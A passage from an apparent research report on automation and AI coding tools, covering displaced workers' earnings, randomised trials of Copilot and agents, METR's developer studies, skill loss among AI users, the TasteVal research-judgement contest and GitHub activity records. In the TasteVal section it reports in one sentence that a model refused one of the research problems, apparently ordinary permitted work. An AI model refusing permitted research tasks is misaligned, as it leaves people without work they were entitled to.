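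Younger women, who had not yet started work, did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city switched, but the share of young women who worked did not measurably change. They took jobs as typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, or as waitresses, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work appearing where workers were available. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

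Automation removed operator jobs equal in number to about 0.7% of all young women in these cities. The estimated change in later entrants' employment rate is close to zero, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points, which just includes a loss as large as the original shock.

### What displaced workers earn afterwards

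The operators' losses are typical of people who lose a job suddenly. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, studied workers who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped, and that pay recovered slowly at best. Five years after losing their jobs, they earned 16% less, according to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

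Obsolete skills seem to explain a large part of the fall in workers' earnings after job loss. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of this fall to technological change. They measured how much the computer and software requirements in each occupation's job advertisements grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with survey data on displaced workers' pay before and after they lost their jobs. Pay fell most for workers from occupations where these requirements had grown most.

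The mechanism is close to the worry about systems administrators. An occupation's skill requirements rise while workers are employed, and they find out when they apply for the same job elsewhere. Suppose an administrator loses a job after ten years of looking after servers by hand. Advertisements for administrators now ask for scripting and cloud experience, so the administrator takes a help-desk job where the old skills still count but the pay is lower. In a question-and-answer piece about the study, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska say that workers who left the most exposed occupations account for the result.

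Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro (2022), in *The Hedgehog's Curse*, found in US and Norwegian data that workers with more specialised knowledge lose more after displacement. The Flash developers who knew mainly Adobe products are a similar case.

Horton and Tambe cite work by Edin and colleagues, who found that workers in declining occupations had surprisingly small earnings losses, far smaller than those of workers who were laid off individually. A gradual decline gives people time to retire, retrain or move before they lose their jobs.

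Tools that augment labour can also harm experienced workers, even when their occupation moves up a layer of abstraction and grows. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the text of patents and job descriptions to separate technologies that save labour in an occupation from those that augment it. Augmenting technologies raised an occupation's total employment and wage bill, as a complement should, but they also predicted lower earnings growth for the older and better-paid people already in it.

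### Four conditions for moving up

These cases and that of cloud computing suggest that workers are more likely to move up if the tool leaves higher-level tasks it can't do, demand is elastic, the change takes longer than a career, and workers have a way to learn the higher-level work.

It is almost true by definition that an occupation survives automation only if some tasks remain for people, but the cases differ in how many remained. Compilers left people nearly all of what Brooks called the essential work. Dial switching left them long-distance calls and maintenance, which needed far fewer people than local calls had. Whether the remaining tasks support as many jobs as before then depends on how elastic demand is, and demand can become less elastic, as it did for cloth after a century of growth.

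The pace of automation matters because people near the end of a career have less time to benefit from retraining. Maas (2021) reports that in the US, limited computer skills at first made older workers more likely to retire as computers spread through workplaces, but this effect began to shrink after 2000 and had disappeared by the mid-2010s. By then, many people in their sixties had used a computer at work for decades.

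The pace of automation that matters to workers is the pace at their own workplace. AT&T did not finish converting its network to dial until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that this was partly because operators' work was tied to nearly every other activity in the business. But the switch at any one exchange took only a few minutes. Depending on the city, a 30-year-old operator could have had decades of work left or none.

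The condition with the most direct evidence from individual workers is having a way to reach the new level. Flash developers could take a small paid project in a new language while still earning from the old one. Telephone operators had no comparable way to become switch technicians. The displaced workers Braxton and Taska studied had to show new skills before an employer would give them a chance to use those skills.

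The table sets the cases against the conditions. Since the conditions come from these same cases, a good fit is no test of them.

| Case | Higher-level tasks left | Elastic demand | Slower than a career | Route to learn | What happened to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Yes, nearly all design | Yes | No, a few years | Yes, on the job | Profession grew; few records of individuals |
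| Cloud | Yes, design, automation and security | Yes for computing, unclear for administrators | Yes, about 20 years | Partly; many had to learn programming | Fewer administrators after 2015; unknown how many moved up |
| Flash | Does not apply; a sideways move | No for Flash, yes for other web work | No, about five years | Yes, paid projects | Hourly pay flat, hours down; oldest third lost pay |
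| Spreadsheets | Yes, analysis and advice | Yes for analysis, less for bookkeeping | Yes, decades | Partly; accounting usually needed a degree | Fewer clerks, better paid; unknown how many became accountants |
| Textiles | Yes, running the machines | Yes, until the mid-20th century | Yes for the industry, no for handloom weavers | Yes in the mills | Jobs grew for a century, then fell |
| Telephone operators | Few | No for local switching | Decades nationally, minutes locally | Mostly no | Many lost work or pay; later entrants found other jobs |

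Compilers do not fit well with the idea that workers cope when change is slow relative to the length of a career. FORTRAN took over much of the work at many installations within a year, and programming thrived. Programmers probably coped because someone who could already plan a calculation in machine instructions could pick up FORTRAN in weeks. Whether workers cope may therefore depend on how fast the change is relative to how much they have to learn, with the length of a career as only a rough guide.

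Flash met neither the demand condition nor the pace condition, yet on average its developers kept their hourly pay, though they lost hours. Their pay held up because there was demand for other skills they had or could quickly learn. Young women entering work in cities that switched to dial telephones benefited in the same way from a growing market for typists. Neither group moved up within the declining trade, so workers can do reasonably well even when the conditions are not met.

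Cloud computing is harder to explain because it meets most of the conditions at least partly, yet both the number of administrators and their relative pay fell after 2015. If graduates and software developers took most of the higher-level jobs, the problem was probably that administrators had no easy route into them. Learning to program is a much bigger step for someone who maintains hardware than learning FORTRAN was for someone who already wrote machine code.

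## Controlled experiments with AI coding tools

An experiment can show how much work an AI coding tool saves, which the history of compilers and cloud services can't. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some people to use the tool and others to work without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that a difference in results then reflects the tool rather than existing differences between the groups.

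Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because those who choose to use it may be keener than their colleagues or have more routine work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) estimated one tool's effect at three companies in two ways. A simple comparison of users with non-users over time, which ignored the random assignment, suggested that the tool raised completed work by about 6%. The estimate that used the random assignment was 26%. At Accenture, a consulting firm, the simple comparison gave the higher estimate, 53% compared with 18%. Chance may explain part of these gaps, because the experimental estimates are imprecise.

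Trials provide much less evidence about jobs. The participants are already employed, and their employer's prices and customers change little during the few months of a trial. In the demand formula, a trial estimates g, the rise in output per developer, but not the price elasticity e, so it can't show whether employment would rise or fall.

An experiment on jobs would have to give the tool to some firms and withhold it from others, which *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) describes as generally infeasible. Firms may also respond to AI by moving tasks between junior and senior roles, which a trial can't detect if everyone keeps their usual work. Cui and colleagues had to set aside another Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after a large layoff, which they do not link to AI, affected 42% of the participants.

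### Autocomplete on one task and in ordinary work

In an early trial, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write an HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Developers with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). At that rate, a developer could complete about 2.3 times as many such tasks in a day.

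Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in ordinary work, using trials that three companies ran in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt it. InfoQ (2024) reports that the version tested was based on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind current ones. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers, and Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order over several weeks. Only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and 30–40% of developers across the companies never tried the tool, so the estimates apply to developers who took it up.

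Copilot increased these developers' completed pull requests by 26%. At Microsoft, where developers had averaged about 0.9 a week, a 26% increase is roughly one more a month. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's increase was statistically significant by itself. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code nearly twice as often, but a smaller share of the attempts succeeded. They may have been accepting suggestions and then compiling to test them.

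The two results are easy to reconcile. If AI cuts coding time by 55.8%, and coding takes a share s of working time, output per hour rises to 1/(1 − 0.558s) times its old level. The gain is 26% when s is about 37%, which is well within the range of 9% to 61% that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Cui and colleagues give much the same explanation and add that Copilot may suit some coding tasks less well. Pull requests also come before release, and Demirer and colleagues find in GitHub records that the effects of AI shrink further by the time software is released.

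### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a more demanding test between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

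METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* notes that outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Checking and correcting the AI's work probably explains some of the slowdown. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. By Mollick's formula, trying AI first saves time only if prompting and checking take less time than the chance of success multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. If 44% of attempts succeed, prompting and checking must take less than about 26 minutes for a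 one-hour task. This is a rough guide, because accepting code is not the same as finishing a task. The agent also had limited abilities, and the developers worked alongside it instead of letting it work alone.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the trial was missing many of the developers and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI.

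By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become popular with open-source developers, and more of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared doing too much the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

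A trial can miss a real gain if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the results will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speedup may be even larger on the tasks missing from the experiment. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

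Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. Value and speed are different measures, but the contrast is a reason to discount the larger figures.

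Comparing two AI tools avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands agent, in which 20 Copilot users solved tasks with both Copilot and OpenHands in random order. This design can show whether an agent is better than autocomplete, but not how much either improves on working by hand. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and a return to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their normal work.

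### Which work and which developers gain most

| Trial | Participants | Work | Tool | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Freelance developers | One new web server | Copilot autocomplete | 56% faster |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers at three companies | Their normal jobs | Copilot autocomplete | 26% more pull requests |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 246 tasks on their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 19% slower |
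| METR, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | Over 800 tasks on their own projects | Newer tools, including agents | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones; both uncertain |

The largest gain came from one of the oldest tools, so up to mid-2025 the kind of work seems to have mattered more than improvements in the tools. Writing a web server from scratch requires no knowledge of an existing system, whereas METR's first group worked on established projects, where changes have to fit a lot of older code. *Engineering Signals* also reports that AI is less effective at writing code with complex dependencies between parts of a program. The second METR trial fits this explanation less well, because some of its new developers worked on smaller, less mature projects, yet the new developers as a group gained less than the returning ones. That difference could be due to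 chance, or to which tasks each group held back.

The trials are also hard to compare because they use different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the tools can support productivity but that the size of the effect depends on context.

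Less experienced developers seem to gain more from autocomplete. At Microsoft, Copilot raised output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, among developers with below-median tenure, and by 8% to 13% among longer-serving developers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this pattern is less certain than summaries of the study often suggest. Studies of customer support and consulting have found similar patterns.

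However, a Google trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found that developers who spent more hours a day on coding were faster with AI. Both findings can be true if general coding skill helps people use AI but knowledge of a particular project makes AI less useful to them. A new employee may need a suggestion about how to use an internal library, but someone who has maintained the project for five years already knows how, and also knows why the obvious change would break something. *Promises, Perils*, a study of 19 developers by Kumar and colleagues, found that the main barrier to using an agent effectively was the agent's lack of this unwritten knowledge.

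Who gains most also matters for pay. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay falls when a tool takes over the expert tasks and rises when it takes over the easy ones. Bennett and colleagues at Stanford designed a much larger trial to test who gains most from newer models. They registered it in August 2026 as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), and the registration includes no results. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India to work without AI, with Copilot and a weaker Claude model, or with Copilot and stronger models too. The 2,556 participants in jobs such as sales and marketing, who typically can't program, all get AI. Everyone has two sessions of three and a half hours to add features to a program the firm built for its own use. In one session they receive exact specifications, and in the other they have to work out the requirements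 from transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague before coding.

The researchers expect AI to help less when people start from an interview. They also expect larger gains for people with more coding knowledge and experience, the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft. Before the trial, they removed every task that the best available model could solve on its first attempt when given only the specification. The results will therefore describe work to which people can still contribute, and may understate how much AI helps with simpler tasks.

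### What people learn when AI writes the code

Developers who move up to checking AI's work need to understand code they didn't write. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people gain that understanding when they use AI to do something new. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so the unfavourable result goes against the company's interests.

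The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding mistakes. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz because AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors.

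The group with AI scored 17% lower and did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI, and more of the errors in the group without AI involved Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught people how the library worked, so participants with AI may have missed some of that practice.

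People used the assistant in different ways, and their scores varied widely:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
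| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Some participants had AI write all their code, while others worked in nearly the same way but then asked questions about the code. The questions took only a few extra minutes, and the group that asked them scored more than twice as high on average. But that group had only two people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask good questions. To show that the questions caused the higher scores, a trial would have to assign people to these ways of working at random.

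The main result is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned, but it covers about an hour of work on a library they had no particular reason to remember. They might have had more reason to learn in their own jobs. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less participation. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. On average, people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

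Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In two pilot studies, about 35% and then 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The trial casts doubt on the idea that juniors will move up by using AI. The Microsoft figures suggest that newer employees gain the most output from AI, but they also have the most left to learn. A manager who counted only pull requests could miss that they were falling behind in debugging, a skill they would need to supervise an agent later.

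### Whether AI can also choose what to do

Handing coding over to AI protects a job only if people remain better than AI at deciding what the code should do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people and AI models on one such decision, which experiments to run in AI research. It was not a randomised trial of a tool. Both the people and the models worked at the higher layer of abstraction, describing experiments to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results.

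The contest had eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt, by a person or a model, could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, within a 120-hour period. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

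Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts. If an expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, a model with that efficiency would take about 17. The confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, supports the model's lead but leaves its size uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one of the problems, so its result comes from the other seven. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

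The leading models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach good results, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023.

TasteVal leaves out many of the decisions a researcher makes, because the organisers chose the problems and every participant could quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had been able to see their scores, so this comparison was unfair to the model, and with only four problems the drop could be chance. But product decisions in ordinary software work rarely come with a score as clear as TasteVal's.

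Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those answers 77% of the time. Its best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while guessing would score about 50%.

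Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either. The best experts did have one advantage in judgement. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

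These results support Korinek and Suh's point that work at a higher layer isn't necessarily harder for a machine. But the experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI, so TasteVal doesn't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do better than Opus 5.5 alone. If the expert adds a lot, the model is a complement and makes the expert's work more valuable. Otherwise, an employer has little reason to pay for both.

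## Records of how developers work with AI

Most trials of AI coding tools test one tool for a few weeks or months. Records of ordinary work cover more people, newer tools and longer periods. But the developers in these records were not randomly assigned to use AI, so researchers need another way to make a fair comparison.

### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues assembled the largest set of records. They combined public activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot and when. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 and three generations of tools. The first generation was autocomplete, and the second was interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches. The third was autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a pull request,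 a proposal to merge a change into a project after review.

The researchers needed to know when each developer started using each tool. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For interactive agents, they used the developer's first recorded use of Copilot's agent mode, or the first time the developer saved a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code. Users of autonomous agents were easier to find because those agents leave a distinctive mark on their pull requests.

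They then paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of the previous year, and compared the two before and after the adoption date, a method called an event study. They used the previous year because a comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would hide part of its effect. Developers who still avoided AI in 2025 might also have been less active in general, which would exaggerate the effect. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, to exclude the initial jump in activity while people tried out the tool.

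Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, when their output would have risen anyway. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid account, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. Commits, which are saved changes to a project, jumped after developers adopted either product. The increase then faded for GitHub Pro but settled at 23% for Docker. Because Docker may itself make developers more productive, the researchers treat 23% as the most that timing could explain. Subtracting 23 points would leave most of the 109% gain they find for interactive agents, but only about a third of the 36% gain for autocomplete.

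They also argue that their autocomplete estimate agrees with the randomised trials by Cui and colleagues, which found a 26% gain in pull requests. The GitHub estimate for pull requests is only 11%. That is compatible with the trials' result, but their confidence interval is too wide for this to be precise confirmation.

The timing of new models is better evidence that AI caused the gains. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits levelled off for some months, then climbed sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. There was no similar rise among early autocomplete users, who had the same model throughout. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect grew mainly because the models improved rather than because developers learned to use them.

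### From lines of code to released software

Developers made about 40% more commits with autocomplete, 140% more after adding interactive agents, and 180% more after also adding autonomous agents. With all three, they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the versions that go out to users.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three |
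|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

These figures average each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who made few commits before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits. Among the most active quarter of developers, commits rose by 21% with autocomplete, 62% with interactive agents and 7% with autonomous ones, or about 90% in total. For people who write software full time, 90% is probably a better guide than 180%.

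The estimate for releases covers far fewer people because it includes only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. Among those who took up Copilot's autonomous agent, that was about one in eight. The estimated increase in releases was 29% for Claude Code, about 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and zero for OpenAI's Codex. Demirer and colleagues suspect that Claude Code attracted more sophisticated developers, which may partly explain its larger effects.

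Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the bottleneck model. They fitted it to the autocomplete figures, which gave their elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the output of each earlier stage. With a 228% increase in lines, these values imply gains of about 55% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, close to the observed gains. They call the result suggestive, and other models could probably fit five mostly declining figures about as well.

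The same two values do not fit interactive agents, whose effects on files, commits and pull requests were about three times as large as predicted. This is probably because agents help with later stages as well as with writing code. The elasticity of 0.25 therefore applies to a 2022 tool that only helped people type code, and is a poor guide to how much agents can eventually raise output.

The gain in finished software matters more for employment than the gain in commits. In the demand formula, 30% more output per developer would raise employment by about 14% at a price elasticity of 1.5 and cut it by 12% at 0.5. At the same elasticities, a 180% gain would raise employment by 67% or cut it by 40%. GitHub doesn't record working hours, though, so some of the extra output may have come from longer days.

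### More apps but no more use

More software reached the app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. The pace did not pick up on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs whose developers seem to use AI less.

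But total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores with usage data, even as the number of apps grew. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

The researchers conclude that consumers did not end up with apps that suited them better. This is slightly overstated, because if the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least a small audience rose from 10,500 to 14,000.

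Flat use could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people have no more time for apps and are slow to discover new ones. Either would count against unlimited demand for software, but Narayanan and Kapoor already expected limits for consumer apps and hope for growth mainly in the software that companies use internally. The most important gap in the study by Demirer and colleagues is that it has no data on this internal software. The study also covers only public projects on GitHub and can judge quality only from ratings and downloads.

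### Whether developers moved away from coding

If AI moves developers up a layer of abstraction, they should spend less effort on code and more on deciding, planning and checking. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite among early Copilot users. GitHub had given free access to maintainers of its most popular projects, using a cutoff in a secret ranking. Developers just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a jump in behaviour there suggests an effect of free access.

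From July 2022, coding's share of recorded activity was 5.4 percentage points higher among developers who qualified for free access to Copilot, and project management's share was 10 points lower. Project management includes handling users' requests, assigning work and reviewing other people's pull requests. Developers with free access also worked with far fewer people. Hoffmann and colleagues think Copilot answered questions that developers would otherwise have asked one another.

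The size of these effects is hard to believe. Near the cutoff, about 16% of eligible developers ever used Copilot, compared with 10% of ineligible developers. Project management made up about 40% of activity, so even if every eligible Copilot user had stopped doing it, its average share would have fallen by about 6.5 percentage points, less than the estimated 10. Unless Copilot users already did much more project management than other developers, something besides their own use of the tool must explain part of the difference.

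Company records show a much smaller shift in the same direction. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to classify about 17 million work tickets from 500 firms. The firms were clients of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work and published the results. Before the firms bought Copilot or Cursor, 54% of a worker's monthly tickets were for coding that required little knowledge of the company. AI adoption raised that share by one percentage point. Chen and Stratton conclude that the tools increased demand for code and did not move engineers towards strategy.

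Ticket counts don't measure how developers divide their time, however. Suppose a developer has 54 coding tickets and 46 others, each taking an hour, and AI halves the time for the coding tickets. Coding falls from 54% of the developer's time to 37%, but the mix of tickets stays the same. Counts of activity on GitHub have the same weakness. Developers could therefore have gained a good deal of time for planning without either study detecting it.

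Both studies mainly concern tools that work alongside the developer, and the pattern seems different for agents that work alone. In *More Than Productivity?*, Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) followed 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of Copilot's autonomous agent in May 2025. Those who delegated to the agent explored more new work without cutting back on existing work, and took on higher-level roles in joint projects. Tang and colleagues describe this as a move from implementing towards deciding, but some of the change may follow automatically from how the agent works. A developer who assigns it a task and then checks its pull request has gone from author to reviewer, even if the task involved no difficult decisions.

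### Who gets the most from agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when the code editor Cursor introduced an agent. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more code changes per week after the agent became the default, relative to organisations without access. They did not reverse more of those changes in the following six months. The comparison includes only 32 organisations, though other parts of the study cover nearly 87,000 developers.

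Developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often for every additional 6.6 years of experience. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more suggestions. Judgement built up on the job may therefore help developers instruct an agent and check its work, which would help senior developers move up a layer of abstraction while leaving juniors behind. Accepting code is only a rough sign of success, since a careless developer would also accept a lot of it.

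About a quarter of the agent's users were not software engineers, and designers accepted its code 14% more often than engineers did. Some coding may therefore be moving from developers to people in other occupations. A designer who can now build a working page saves a developer some work, but may be less likely than a developer to notice what is wrong with the page.

Developers also gave agents more to do as models improved. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a second study with Sarkar, which covered 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Demirer and colleagues cite its main finding that developers sent agents 44% more messages per week after two stronger models were released in late 2025, and that most of the increase was in complex tasks. This is expected if making work easier leads people to ask for more of it, although Cursor published the summary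 and profits from heavier use.

### What developers ask AI to do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 complete sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a program that logs their conversations with an agent and records whether they or the agent wrote each line of code. They are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so other developers may well delegate less.

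On average, agents wrote 55% of the lines that developers committed, but few sessions were close to that average. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, and in 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months.

Developers still had plenty to do when they delegated the writing of code to an agent. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of exchanges, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in a commit. An automated scan found 3.8 times as many security flaws per line in code from sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything as in code that people wrote themselves.

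Baumann and colleagues found that only 12% of messages asked for new code. Another 18% asked about existing code, 13% concerned version control (saving and merging changes) and 12% concerned debugging. LeadDev reports that in Sarkar's data, nearly two in three first messages to Cursor's agent asked it to write code. The shares may differ because Baumann and colleagues count every message, and a single request for code can lead to many questions and corrections.

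Older surveys show developers using AI less for tasks other than writing code. Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, surveyed 109 people, mostly developers in Germany, between April and August 2025. Of these, 70% used AI at least a few times a week to complete or generate code, 36% to fix bugs and 25% for testing. In 18 earlier interviews, people said they were writing less code and spending more time reviewing and debugging what AI produced. One survey respondent feared that "all we will have left are the slow and tedious parts". The respondents were volunteers recruited through industry contacts and LinkedIn, so the exact percentages may not apply to German developers as a whole.

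In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) observed 22 developers at the software company SAP over four days. The developers liked AI most for repetitive, structured tasks. Autocomplete and chat each made tasks feel easier, but using both on the same task reduced the benefit. In development-heavy work, interacting with AI itself took mental effort. Supervising an AI tool may therefore be more tiring than doing the work oneself, even when it is faster.

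None of these studies measures how much developers use AI to keep software running after release. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, proposes a framework in which agents sort through alerts and repair faults while a person approves each release, but gives no figures on how many teams work this way.

### Seven tasks compared

In the table, "mostly substituted" means that AI does most of the task instead of a person, and "sped up" means that a person still does it with AI's help. The ratings are judgements based on evidence of uneven quality.

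| Task | Change so far | Evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Little changed | Baumann and colleagues: people still set the goal, and corrected or interrupted agents in half of exchanges | 2026 |
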